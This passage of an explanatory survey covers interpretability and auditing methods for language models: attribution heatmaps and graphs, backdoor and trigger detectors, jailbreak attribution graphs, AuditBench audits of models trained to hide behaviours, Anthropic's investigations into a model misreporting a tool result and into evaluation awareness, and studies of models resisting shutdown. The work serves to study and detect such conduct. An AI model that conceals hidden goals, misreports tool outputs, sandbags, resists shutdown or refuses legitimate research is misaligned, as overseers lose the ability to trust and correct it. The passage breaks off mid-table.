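| Benchmark | What it tests | Average prompt length, in tokens | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

Overall, about 196 of 926 failures were usable. On IFEval and GAIA2, roughly two-thirds of the failures were unusable because no alternative token would have corrected the answer. On EvalPlus, the most common reason was that nobody could identify the first wrong token.

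This selection favours token-level explanations because it kept only the failures that a single token could repair. It would have excluded a plan that goes wrong gradually over twenty steps. An auditor can't assume that the results apply to the four-fifths of failures that were excluded.

The position of the error is also somewhat uncertain. On the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, at least two of the four models agreed on the position to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, but on the exact token in only 56% to 74%. Each set of scores explains one token, so moving the target by one position changes what the scores explain.

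### What the heatmaps explained

The researchers scored tokens with AttnLRP and displayed the scores as heatmaps, with red for tokens that supported the wrong choice and blue for tokens that opposed it. The heatmap alone explained most of the usable cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, many errors remained unexplained even after the researchers examined the graph. In a further analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heatmap explained 34, and the researchers turned to the graph for the other 23. Tan and colleagues describe these 57 as all the usable cases from the three benchmarks, but the shares in the table imply about 145, so it is unclear how many cases some of their results are based on.

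In one IFEval prompt, a user asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then adds a comma, where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against this choice, but the heatmap shows no such effect. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the same word clearly counts against the comma. Tan and colleagues call this underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. The opposite occurred in a coding task, where the small model started a loop at the number *a* instead of at the smaller of two numbers, apparently because an earlier "(a" in the prompt had too much influence.

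These explanations are plausible, but calling something "underweighted" is a judgement about what its score should have been. A low score can also come from two large effects that cancel out, as with the second "John" in the indirect-object prompts. An auditor could test the comma explanation by rewording the ban or moving it closer to the answer, then checking whether the comma disappears.

The MATH failures show a limit of token scores in general. In one, the model had to continue "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" and chose the digit 0 instead of 1. The prompt contained everything the model needed and no misleading words. The mistake happened during the calculation, so there may be no token for a heatmap to highlight.

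People also had to judge whether a heatmap explained a failure, and at first they often disagreed. Choosing from three outcomes, two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After they discussed the definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%. The discussion made the labels more consistent, but annotators who share a definition of a good explanation can still both accept a wrong one.

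A masking test provides some evidence that doesn't depend on annotators. In 60 randomly chosen failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the model stopped predicting the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. Both LRP methods succeeded in all 60 cases. However, the sample included MATH problems, and annotators had found many of those failures unexplained. An auditor may therefore be able to change a wrong answer by masking a couple of tokens without learning why the model gave it. The researchers also counted any change from the wrong token as a success, even if the new token was wrong too.

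Tan and colleagues then gave the small model's IFEval failures to larger versions of the model. The scores became more negative as model size increased, particularly for the words of the instruction. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models rely more on the user's instruction. Part of the change is automatic, however, because AttnLRP scores add up roughly to the logit difference. The scores therefore tend to become negative whenever a model gives the right token a higher logit than the wrong one, whatever the cause. The shift in the instruction words' scores is more informative than the shift in the total.

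Nearly all the results here are for very small models. Qwen3-0.6B produced the failures on three benchmarks, and Qwen3-4B produced those on GAIA2. Current assistants are far larger and may fail for other reasons.

### A failure that only the graph clarified

The graphs in this study differ from those in circuit tracing because they need no transcoder. Each node is the whole residual stream at one position and layer, and its score is its contribution to the logit difference. To find how much of the score at position *j* in a later layer came from position *i* in an earlier one, the researchers used gradient times input again:

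$$A_{i \to j} = h_i \cdot \nabla_{h_i}\left(h'_j \cdot g_j\right)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h'_j$ are the two residual streams, and $g_j$, which is held fixed, is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to $h'_j$. A separate backward pass for every position would take too long, so several positions are traced in parallel as a batch. This makes it feasible to build graphs for prompts too long for most circuit-tracing tools.

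In the case that needed a graph, a user asks for two names, in double angle brackets, for a new tonic. The user then adds an instruction that begins "First repeat the request above word for word". Qwen3-0.6B repeats the request correctly and should then start its answer with "<<", but it writes "First" instead. The logit difference between the two is 5.25.

In the heatmap, the word "First" in the prompt strongly supports the wrong token, while "<<" and "brackets" oppose it, but an auditor can't see from these scores why the model still writes the wrong token. The graph shows how the scores change across layers. In the lower layers, the scores of "First" and "<<" grow at similar rates. At layer 16, the score of "<<" jumps in size from 6.72 to 14.0 because the words "brackets such as" contribute to it, and it overtakes the score of "First". After that, "First" makes large contributions to the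 final position in layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" does so only in layers 22 and 24. The contributions from "First" add up to more, so the model writes the wrong token.

This shows an auditor that something in the late layers is decisive, but not what it is. In the prompt, "First" comes right after the request, so the model may simply have continued copying, perhaps with induction heads like those that complete "Aunt Sally". The graph can't confirm this because its nodes are whole residual streams, without separate heads or features. Summing over a stream's dimensions can also hide effects that cancel out. Tan and colleagues left the finer analysis to future work and did not intervene on the layers they identified. An obvious next step would be to patch the heads in layers 18, 20 and 23.

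They also tried to sort the 23 graphs into types of failure automatically. Grouping them by how the score built up over the layers gave three clusters, one with only three members. The clusters were almost unrelated to where the score came from, so for now a person has to read each graph.

### Finding a trigger word

Researchers can't be sure what caused most benchmark failures, so they can't say how often an explanation is right. Backdoored models are a better test of explanations. They behave normally until their input contains a certain trigger, and whoever planted the trigger knows what it is.

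Token scores do well when the trigger is a single odd word. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, tested a defence on three small classifiers, BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, that sorted film reviews by sentiment or news articles by topic. The triggers were short, rare words that made the classifier choose a particular label. The defence relies on the tendency of such a word to dominate both the attention weights and the gradients. For each token, it multiplies two numbers:

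$$\text{score}_k = (c_k - \bar c) \cdot \frac{g_k}{\bar g}$$

Here $c_k$ is the total attention that token *k* receives from all tokens, averaged over heads and layers, and $g_k$ is the length of the gradient of the predicted label's logit with respect to the token's embedding. The bars mark averages over the sentence. Suppose that in a five-token sentence the trigger receives 3 units of attention and each other token receives 0.5, so the average is 1. If the gradient lengths are 8 for the trigger and 0.5 for each other token, their average is 2. The trigger then scores (3 − 1) × 8/2 = 8, and every other token scores −0.125.

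The defence treats an input as suspicious if the highest score in the sentence exceeds a threshold. For BERT and DistilBERT, Das and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean inputs would exceed it. The defence then changes a character or two in the top-scoring words of a suspicious input and runs the classifier again. For BERT, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. Across all three models, the rate was at most 9% in 26 of 27 combinations. In the remaining one, an attack on ALBERT still succeeded 20% of the time.

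This is indirect evidence that the scores find the trigger. If changing the top-scoring words disables the backdoor nearly every time, those words must usually include the trigger. Attention weights are also more useful here than earlier tests would suggest, probably because a planted word that overrides the whole sentence is much easier to find than the ordinary words in an agreement task. Combining attention with gradients still worked better than using either alone.

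ALBERT was harder, and Das and colleagues lowered its threshold to the 65th percentile, so about 35% of clean inputs would count as suspicious. All of these models output one of a few labels, so the results may not carry over to a chat model that writes paragraphs.

### Triggers that depend on context

A trigger can be a fact the model infers, as well as a specific word. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) included a backdoor that depended on the user's profession, which the model had to infer from a short biography. In such a case, several ordinary words may each supply part of the evidence. None of them needs an unusually high score, and if one is changed, the rest may still set off the backdoor.

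Their detector doesn't score tokens. It attributes the model's output to a set of trusted examples, on which the auditor believes the model works normally, and treats an output as suspicious if these examples can't account for it. The detector makes many small, partly random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures how unlikely the altered model finds its original answer to the new prompt, and does the same for the trusted examples. If the new prompt relies on the same internal computation as the trusted ones, these losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation:

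$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(x; w),\ \ell(z; w)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the trusted set, $\ell$ the loss and $w$ the altered weights. A low score suggests the output came from an unusual mechanism. The reasoning is that a backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so it has to use directions in the weights that barely affect ordinary prompts.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared this with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The table gives the probability that a detector finds a randomly chosen triggered prompt more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one (AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing:

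| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | **1.000** |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | **0.992** |
| Inferred profession | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | **0.982** |
| Trained to evade activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | **1.000** |

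All five detectors detected the fixed phrase once the model had learned it well. When the trigger was the inferred profession, three of the four activation detectors did worse than guessing or only slightly better, while functional attribution did almost as well as it had with the phrase. Functional attribution also remained effective when the model had been trained to make its activations look normal.

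The comparison did not include token scores, so it can't show how badly they would do on the inferred trigger. Functional attribution also produces a different kind of result. It flags a prompt without indicating which part of it is responsible or which component responded, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect auditors to examine flagged prompts with other interpretability methods. It can still help auditors sort cases. In a model with two separate backdoors, the outputs of each backdoor formed their own cluster, so the correlations may reveal whether two bad answers have the same cause.

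The method takes a lot of compute because it needs many gradient steps and re-evaluates every prompt after each one. It also needs trusted examples, and an auditor who doubts a model may not know which of its answers to trust. Even very good detectors can produce many false alarms when triggers are rare. If a detector flagged 1% of ordinary prompts and one prompt in 100,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each trigger.

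### Locating a trigger and discovering one

In all these backdoor tests, the researchers supplied inputs that contained the trigger. This is realistic for a monitor that checks incoming prompts, because the trigger has to appear before it can do any harm. It is less realistic for an audit before release, when the auditor may not have any prompt that sets off the backdoor.

She has to search for the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying every single-token trigger would take 50,000 runs per test prompt, and trying every ordered pair would take 2.5 billion. Das and colleagues note that this is why methods for reconstructing unknown triggers come to require a lot of computation. And nobody can list every situation that a model might infer from context, such as a profession, a date or the impression that no one is watching.

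A method that locates triggers with a high success rate is useful once an auditor has a prompt that produces a suspicious answer and wants to know which part of the prompt caused it. That success rate doesn't mean the method can show that a model has no triggers.

### Which words lead to a harmful answer

With harmful prompts, the auditor has an answer to explain, but it may be too long for a single pair of tokens to represent. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) avoid this problem in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* by scoring words by their effect on the meaning of the whole response.

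Their method, ConceptX, considers only content words such as nouns and verbs. It keeps a random subset of them, removes the others or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms, and lets the model answer the altered prompt. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the cosine similarity to a target vector shows how much of the original meaning has survived. If $v(S)$ is this similarity when the prompt keeps the subset $S$, the score of a word *c* is

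$$\phi(c) = \operatorname{mean}_{S \ni c} v(S) - \operatorname{mean}_{S \not\ni c} v(S)$$

For instance, if the similarity averages 0.8 with the word and 0.3 without it, the word scores 0.5. The target is normally the model's original answer, but can be a single concept such as "harmful". Since ConceptX only needs the model's answers, it works on models whose internals the auditor can't access.

Amara and colleagues first tested ConceptX on 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and tended to produce stereotyped answers. In all three models tested, ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases. TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%. ConceptX had an advantage because it ignores function words and so had fewer words to rank. It did best when the target was the word "woman" or "man", but an auditor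 who can supply that target already suspects that gender affects the answer. A low rank for the gender word also isn't necessarily an error, since some of the answers may not have depended on gender.

They then took 1,113 attack prompts and removed the word that each method considered most responsible for the answer of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Another model judged whether the new answer was safe:

| Change to the prompt | Attacks that succeeded |
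|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Random word removed | 38.3% |
| Prompt paraphrased | 32.8% |
| TokenSHAP's top word removed | 31.2% |
| ConceptX's top word removed | 24.2% |
| Word chosen by GPT-4o mini removed | 23.3% |
| Safety reminder added | 22.3% |

ConceptX roughly halved the success rate, and the word it ranked highest mattered considerably more than a random one. Using "harmful" as the target was worse, at 31.5%. But GPT-4o mini did slightly better than ConceptX just by reading the prompt and naming the word it thought responsible. It had no access to Mistral's computation and didn't need to run Mistral on altered prompts. For this purpose, attribution gave the auditor no advantage over a sensible guess.

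Treating the top word as the cause has another problem. Amara and colleagues point out that nouns usually carry the harmful meaning. Removing the noun that names a dangerous substance may make the request harmless, in which case a safe answer is unsurprising. The result explains why the original answer was about that substance, but an auditor wants to know why the model didn't refuse. To find out, she would have to leave the harmful request unchanged and vary the words around it.

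### Comparing graphs of ordinary and attacked prompts

Attribution graphs could in principle show what an attack changes inside the model. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, built graphs on Llama-2-7B-chat for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one ordinary request and one attempted jailbreak. They matched the features in each pair's graphs and measured how much the graphs differed overall, how many features weakened, how many new ones appeared, and how much the strongest paths changed. For the last measure, *path rerouting*, they took the 20 strongest paths in the ordinary request's graph, multiplied the edge weights along each path to get its weight, and averaged the relative change in those weights. A path whose weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2 has changed by 0.6.

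Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting was the only measure that correlated significantly with success (correlation 0.46, p = 0.010). Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful attacks route computation around the model's safety mechanisms instead of switching them off.

Four successes are weak evidence for this conclusion. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.72, and one of the four answers began "As a responsible and ethical AI language" before going on to technical content. If a different judge had counted it as a refusal, only three successes would remain. The pairs are also poorly matched. In one, the ordinary prompt asks about photosynthesis and the attack tells the model to ignore its training, so the graphs could differ because of the subject, the wording or the attack.

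The graphs depended heavily on error nodes. The replacement model's predictions were almost identical to the original model's when these nodes were included, but very different without them (the average divergence rose from 0.0014 to 47). This suggests that the features alone captured little of the computation the researchers wanted to compare.

Wagle and colleagues tested their explanation by switching off the three new features with the largest activations in each successful attack. The model never refused. The effect may be spread over many features, as they suggest, but they may also have chosen features that responded to the new subject rather than to the attack. The pills jailbreak that ADAG analysed was a better test in this respect, because all the prompts were versions of the same request.

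## Audits of models for hidden behaviour

An auditor who suspects a model is hiding something may have no failed answer or known trigger to start from, so she has to find the behaviour before she can explain it. Researchers practise such audits in *auditing games*, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and others, who don't know what it is, try to identify it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high training scores by exploiting flaws in how they are calculated) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

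This is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to show which methods work best, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Auditors have done worse in other games. In one by Taylor and colleagues, also from 2025, auditors who had access only to the models' outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests. *AuditBench* replaces the human teams with a language model, which can repeat an audit as often as needed.

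### How the AuditBench audits work

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one version gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

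The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. One method trained the model to imitate answers from which another model had removed the disclosure. A stricter method also used the original disclosures as examples of answers to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

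The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most configurations it gets one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another model judges any of them to be right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, or 896 times per tool. An auditor allowed only one guess would probably do worse.

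### What the tools added

*AuditBench* compares 13 configurations, the first of which is chat alone. Several others use *black-box* tools, which work only with the model's input and output text. With *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. With *user sampling*, which Marks and colleagues introduced, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Each of these three tools also has a *scaffolded* version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the results to the agent at once.

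| What the agent could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | **58.0%** |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat with honesty steering | 22.3% |

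Honesty steering is one of five *white-box* tools, which read or change the model's activations. It adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to try to make the model more honest. A second steering tool uses a vector derived from prefills that tend to produce confessions. The other three show the agent what is in the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders list the active features, and the *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activations to show which tokens score highest there. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

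Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none |
| Invented documents | Stricter method | 3.5 percentage points worse than chat alone |
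| Conversations | Stricter method | 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone |

Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the strongest of the five, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. But black-box tools also did poorly on the hardest models. When a model had been trained on conversations with the stricter method, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The 86.6% that scaffolded text completion achieved on the easiest models is probably due in part to their training, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may simply write another such document.

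A tool's average effect can hide cases where it makes a big difference. For example, one of the behaviours is scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. In an easy version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in only 1 of 16 audits by chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. The active features included some for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent did even better with activation oracles (14 of 16) and with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion (15 of 16 each).

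The comparison is a little unfair to the white-box tools, apart from steering. Their readings came from 50 prompts that the agent couldn't change, while it could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to try next. If a behaviour appears only when someone discusses a bill, those 50 prompts may never activate the relevant features. The sparse autoencoders were also made for the original Llama model, so they may have missed some of what the additional training changed. The results therefore apply to the tools as the agent received them, and a better design might get more out of the same activations.

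### Evidence that the agent did not use

Running the agent 896 times for every change to a tool would take too long, so the researchers developed the tools with quicker tests. In one, they gave a tool's outputs to a language model in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, they gave a model a description of the behaviour and had it judge whether each output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

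One reason is that the agent used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never called it. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions helped because they generated varied inputs automatically.

Tools could also distract the agent. With Petri's transcripts, it found a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. But its success at finding another behaviour, withholding information out of concern for animals, fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering caused a different problem, often making models admit to faults they didn't have.

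The agent also sometimes saw the right evidence without recognising what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. Its sparse autoencoder features included a reasonable clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. This also happened without white-box tools. When Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

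Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour unprompted. This is a reason to be cautious about published examples in which people use a tool to find a behaviour they planted themselves. The same probably applies to large attribution graphs, but none of the 13 configurations in *AuditBench* includes circuit tracing or token attribution, so its results are not evidence for or against either method.

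### A behaviour that nobody had planted

The researchers also found an unintended fault when they had a language model search 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. Some target models continued past the end of their answer and wrote a made-up reply from the user. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts sampled for a closer check, and almost all of these cases came from models trained with the stricter concealment method.

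The cause was a bug in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate of made-up replies in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. They then repeated all the experiments.

This was a small but real audit for unknown behaviour, and it succeeded without examining the models' internals. The researchers read many outputs, found a pattern, traced it to the training data and confirmed the cause by removing it. Outside auditors often can't do the last two steps because they lack the data and the means to retrain the model.

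### A test of token scores and circuit tracing

*Pando* did test both methods, though on a much narrower task. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, each prompt describes a situation with ten fields, such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on, and the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields.

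An agent sees ten of the model's decisions and has to predict the other 90 in the test set. It may also receive the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten prompts. GPT-5.1 turns this information into a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the new prompts.

The researchers also varied what the models would say about themselves. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant fields, and the rest received no training in explanation. Without this variation, a tool might seem useful only because nobody had asked the model. *Pando* expresses the point as a bound on what a tool can add:

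$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy achievable with the given information, $D$ is the ten examples, $V$ is the model's explanation and $W$ is the tool's output. The term $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision $Y$ on a new prompt $X$ beyond what $X$, $D$ and $V$ already reveal. If $I$ is 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most 5 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully and honestly, $I$ is zero and no tool can raise accuracy.

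These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| What the agent received besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| Gradient scores for the fields | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP scores for the fields | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
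| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradient and RelP scores, both forms of input attribution, were the only white-box tools that helped consistently. Asking the model for explanations worked best when they were correct and backfired when they were false. Circuit tracing made almost no difference. It used ready-made transcoders for Gemma 2, which may not represent a rule the model learned later.

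RelP was better at showing which fields mattered than these accuracies suggest. For models without explanation training, it raised the agent's F1 score for naming the right fields, which penalizes both missed and wrongly named fields, from 61.6% to 78.4%. But knowing the fields doesn't reveal the thresholds, and every method's accuracy was close to 60% on the most complicated rules. Scores from sparse autoencoders separated relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance. They mostly reflected which fields were in the prompt, whereas the gradient-based scores reflected whether the model used them.

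The researchers also wrote a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It uses no information from inside the model, and it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. This is about as good as gradient scores and, when explanations were false, practically as good as RelP. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that are decision trees, and no real auditor would know that the rule was one. Still, the agent could have gained part of the benefit of the token scores by reasoning better about the examples it already had.

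*Pando* is the best evidence so far that token scores can help predict what a model will do, but its result for circuit tracing is a reason for caution about that method. The agent was given the decision to study and ten fields that might matter, and it could not choose its own prompts. In an open-ended audit, most of the work is deciding what to ask. An auditor might reasonably use token scores once she suspects a particular decision, but she has little reason to expect much from them before then.

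### Attribution graphs in the audit of a released model

Developers have begun to use these methods on models before releasing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes two investigations that use attribution graphs.

The first began when automated tests found that the model sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was lying.

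The graph contained two competing paths. One ran from the tool's result through an "ends in 92" feature. The other, which was stronger, ran from the user's question, where the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, through an "ends in 91" feature. Anthropic concluded that the wrong report came from attention to this earlier calculation rather than an intention to deceive.

A graph suits this case because the auditor had a specific output, a natural alternative to it and two explanations to choose between. The graph explains why the model wrote one number instead of the other, but it doesn't fully explain why the model presented its own number as the tool's. The deception features became active after the model wrote "491", and an activation oracle described the next step as the completion of a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message,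 it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic interprets this as evidence that the model put in the number without intending to deceive, then recognised the discrepancy but did not correct it.

The second investigation concerned what Anthropic calls *answer thrashing*. During training, the model worked out several times that the area of a triangle was 24, but kept writing 48, produced long complaints about this and finally gave 48 as its answer. In the graph, the "48" traced back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle also described 48 as the standard answer, based on the model's activations at that point. This suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The training records support this, since a faulty label had rewarded the model for answering 48.

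Anthropic reports no intervention on either graph. For the tool result, the researchers could have suppressed the "ends in 91" feature on the question and checked whether the model then reported 492. Changing the prompt would also have tested this idea. If the tool returned something the model couldn't work out in advance, such as a random number, the model should report it correctly. The explanation of the triangle case depends less on the graph because the faulty label provides independent evidence.

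Anthropic also used other tools to investigate several behaviours. Activation oracles showed that when early versions of the model answered English prompts in another language, they had inferred the user's native language long before replying. When the model refused to help with legitimate safety research, features for harmful requests were already active on the user's prompt, which suggests that it did interpret the request as harmful.

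Anthropic intervened on the model to find out whether it behaves well only because it thinks someone is testing it. The researchers computed vectors that distinguish prompts about a test from prompts about a real conversation, and weakened them in the residual stream during automated audits. Weakening one of the vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly because the model cooperated more often with misuse and harmful system prompts. Random vectors had much smaller effects. In separate tests for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes, bad behaviour stayed near zero.

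This experiment bears more directly on hidden dispositions than either graph does, because it tests how the model would behave if it were less suspicious. But Anthropic points out that noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, weakening the vector damages a skill the model would also use with real users, which could also explain the result.

### A case decided by editing the prompt

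An auditor can sometimes choose between explanations without looking inside the model. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In their version of the experiment, the model works through a series of maths problems by repeatedly requesting the next one. Partway through, it learns that the next request will shut it down, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. Resistance could mean that the model wants to survive, or that it doesn't know which of two instructions comes first. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it kept returning to the unfinished task. They then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

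| Instructions and situation | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The user warns that a shutdown may come and says to allow it | 84% |
| The user adds that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

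The last two rows are the most informative. A model trying to survive should have resisted more when threatened with replacement, and finishing the maths problems should not have made it allow shutdown. Given the same clear instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each.

The 7% overstates the original problem, because the team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. In many of those runs, the model only tried to submit its answers early or save them. It also often raised the possibility of a trick. In 89% of the runs where it had received a warning and still didn't comply at once, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

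The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its clearer instructions would work everywhere. Even zero failures in 1,000 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade's own attempts at clearer instructions did not eliminate the resistance, and the DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's prompts worked less well than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also reports that behaviour depended on how clear and strong the instruction was. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

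Critics of the DeepMind study argued in the discussion below it that "instruction ambiguity" is the wrong lesson. They said the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, which is the reasoning that makes people worry about more capable systems, and that an explicit order merely outweighed that reasoning. The researchers replied that a goal the user sets in a prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries from one situation to the next. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether it is reassuring that a clear instruction outweighs the model's reasoning.

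Prompt edits can't settle that disagreement as long as the goal itself comes from the prompt. One commenter suggested instilling the goal by fine-tuning and repeating the test. One of the researchers expected the model to resist more strongly in that case.

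## What context-mixing scores add when components can be tested directly

The shutdown experiments showed how much an auditor can learn by changing one instruction and running the model again. If she has access to the model's internals, she can test a single connection the same way, by blocking attention from one position to another and checking whether the answer changes. Context-mixing scores estimate how much information passes along such connections. It isn't obvious why she would want an estimate when she can block the connection itself.

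### Two ways to cut a connection

Most mixing scores, including rollout and ALTI, are computed from an ordinary run of the model. Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, instead intervenes on the run by setting one token's value vectors to zero in every head of a layer while keeping the attention weights unchanged. However, it only measures the resulting change in a representation, and that change may not affect the model's answer.

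Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, use a different method to cut connections, called *attention knockout*. It sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the weight on that connection becomes zero and the other weights grow so that they still add up to one. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the researcher measures the change in the probability of the answer.

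The two cuts can give very different results. In the earlier example with three tokens, the attention weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the output was (1.36, 1.2). Knocking out token 1 raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the output becomes

$$(1,1) + 0.75\,(1,0) + 0.25\,(0,2) = (1.75,\ 1.5)$$

These are the results for all three tokens, with the length of the change in the output:

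| Token | Output with its value set to zero | Change | Output after knockout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
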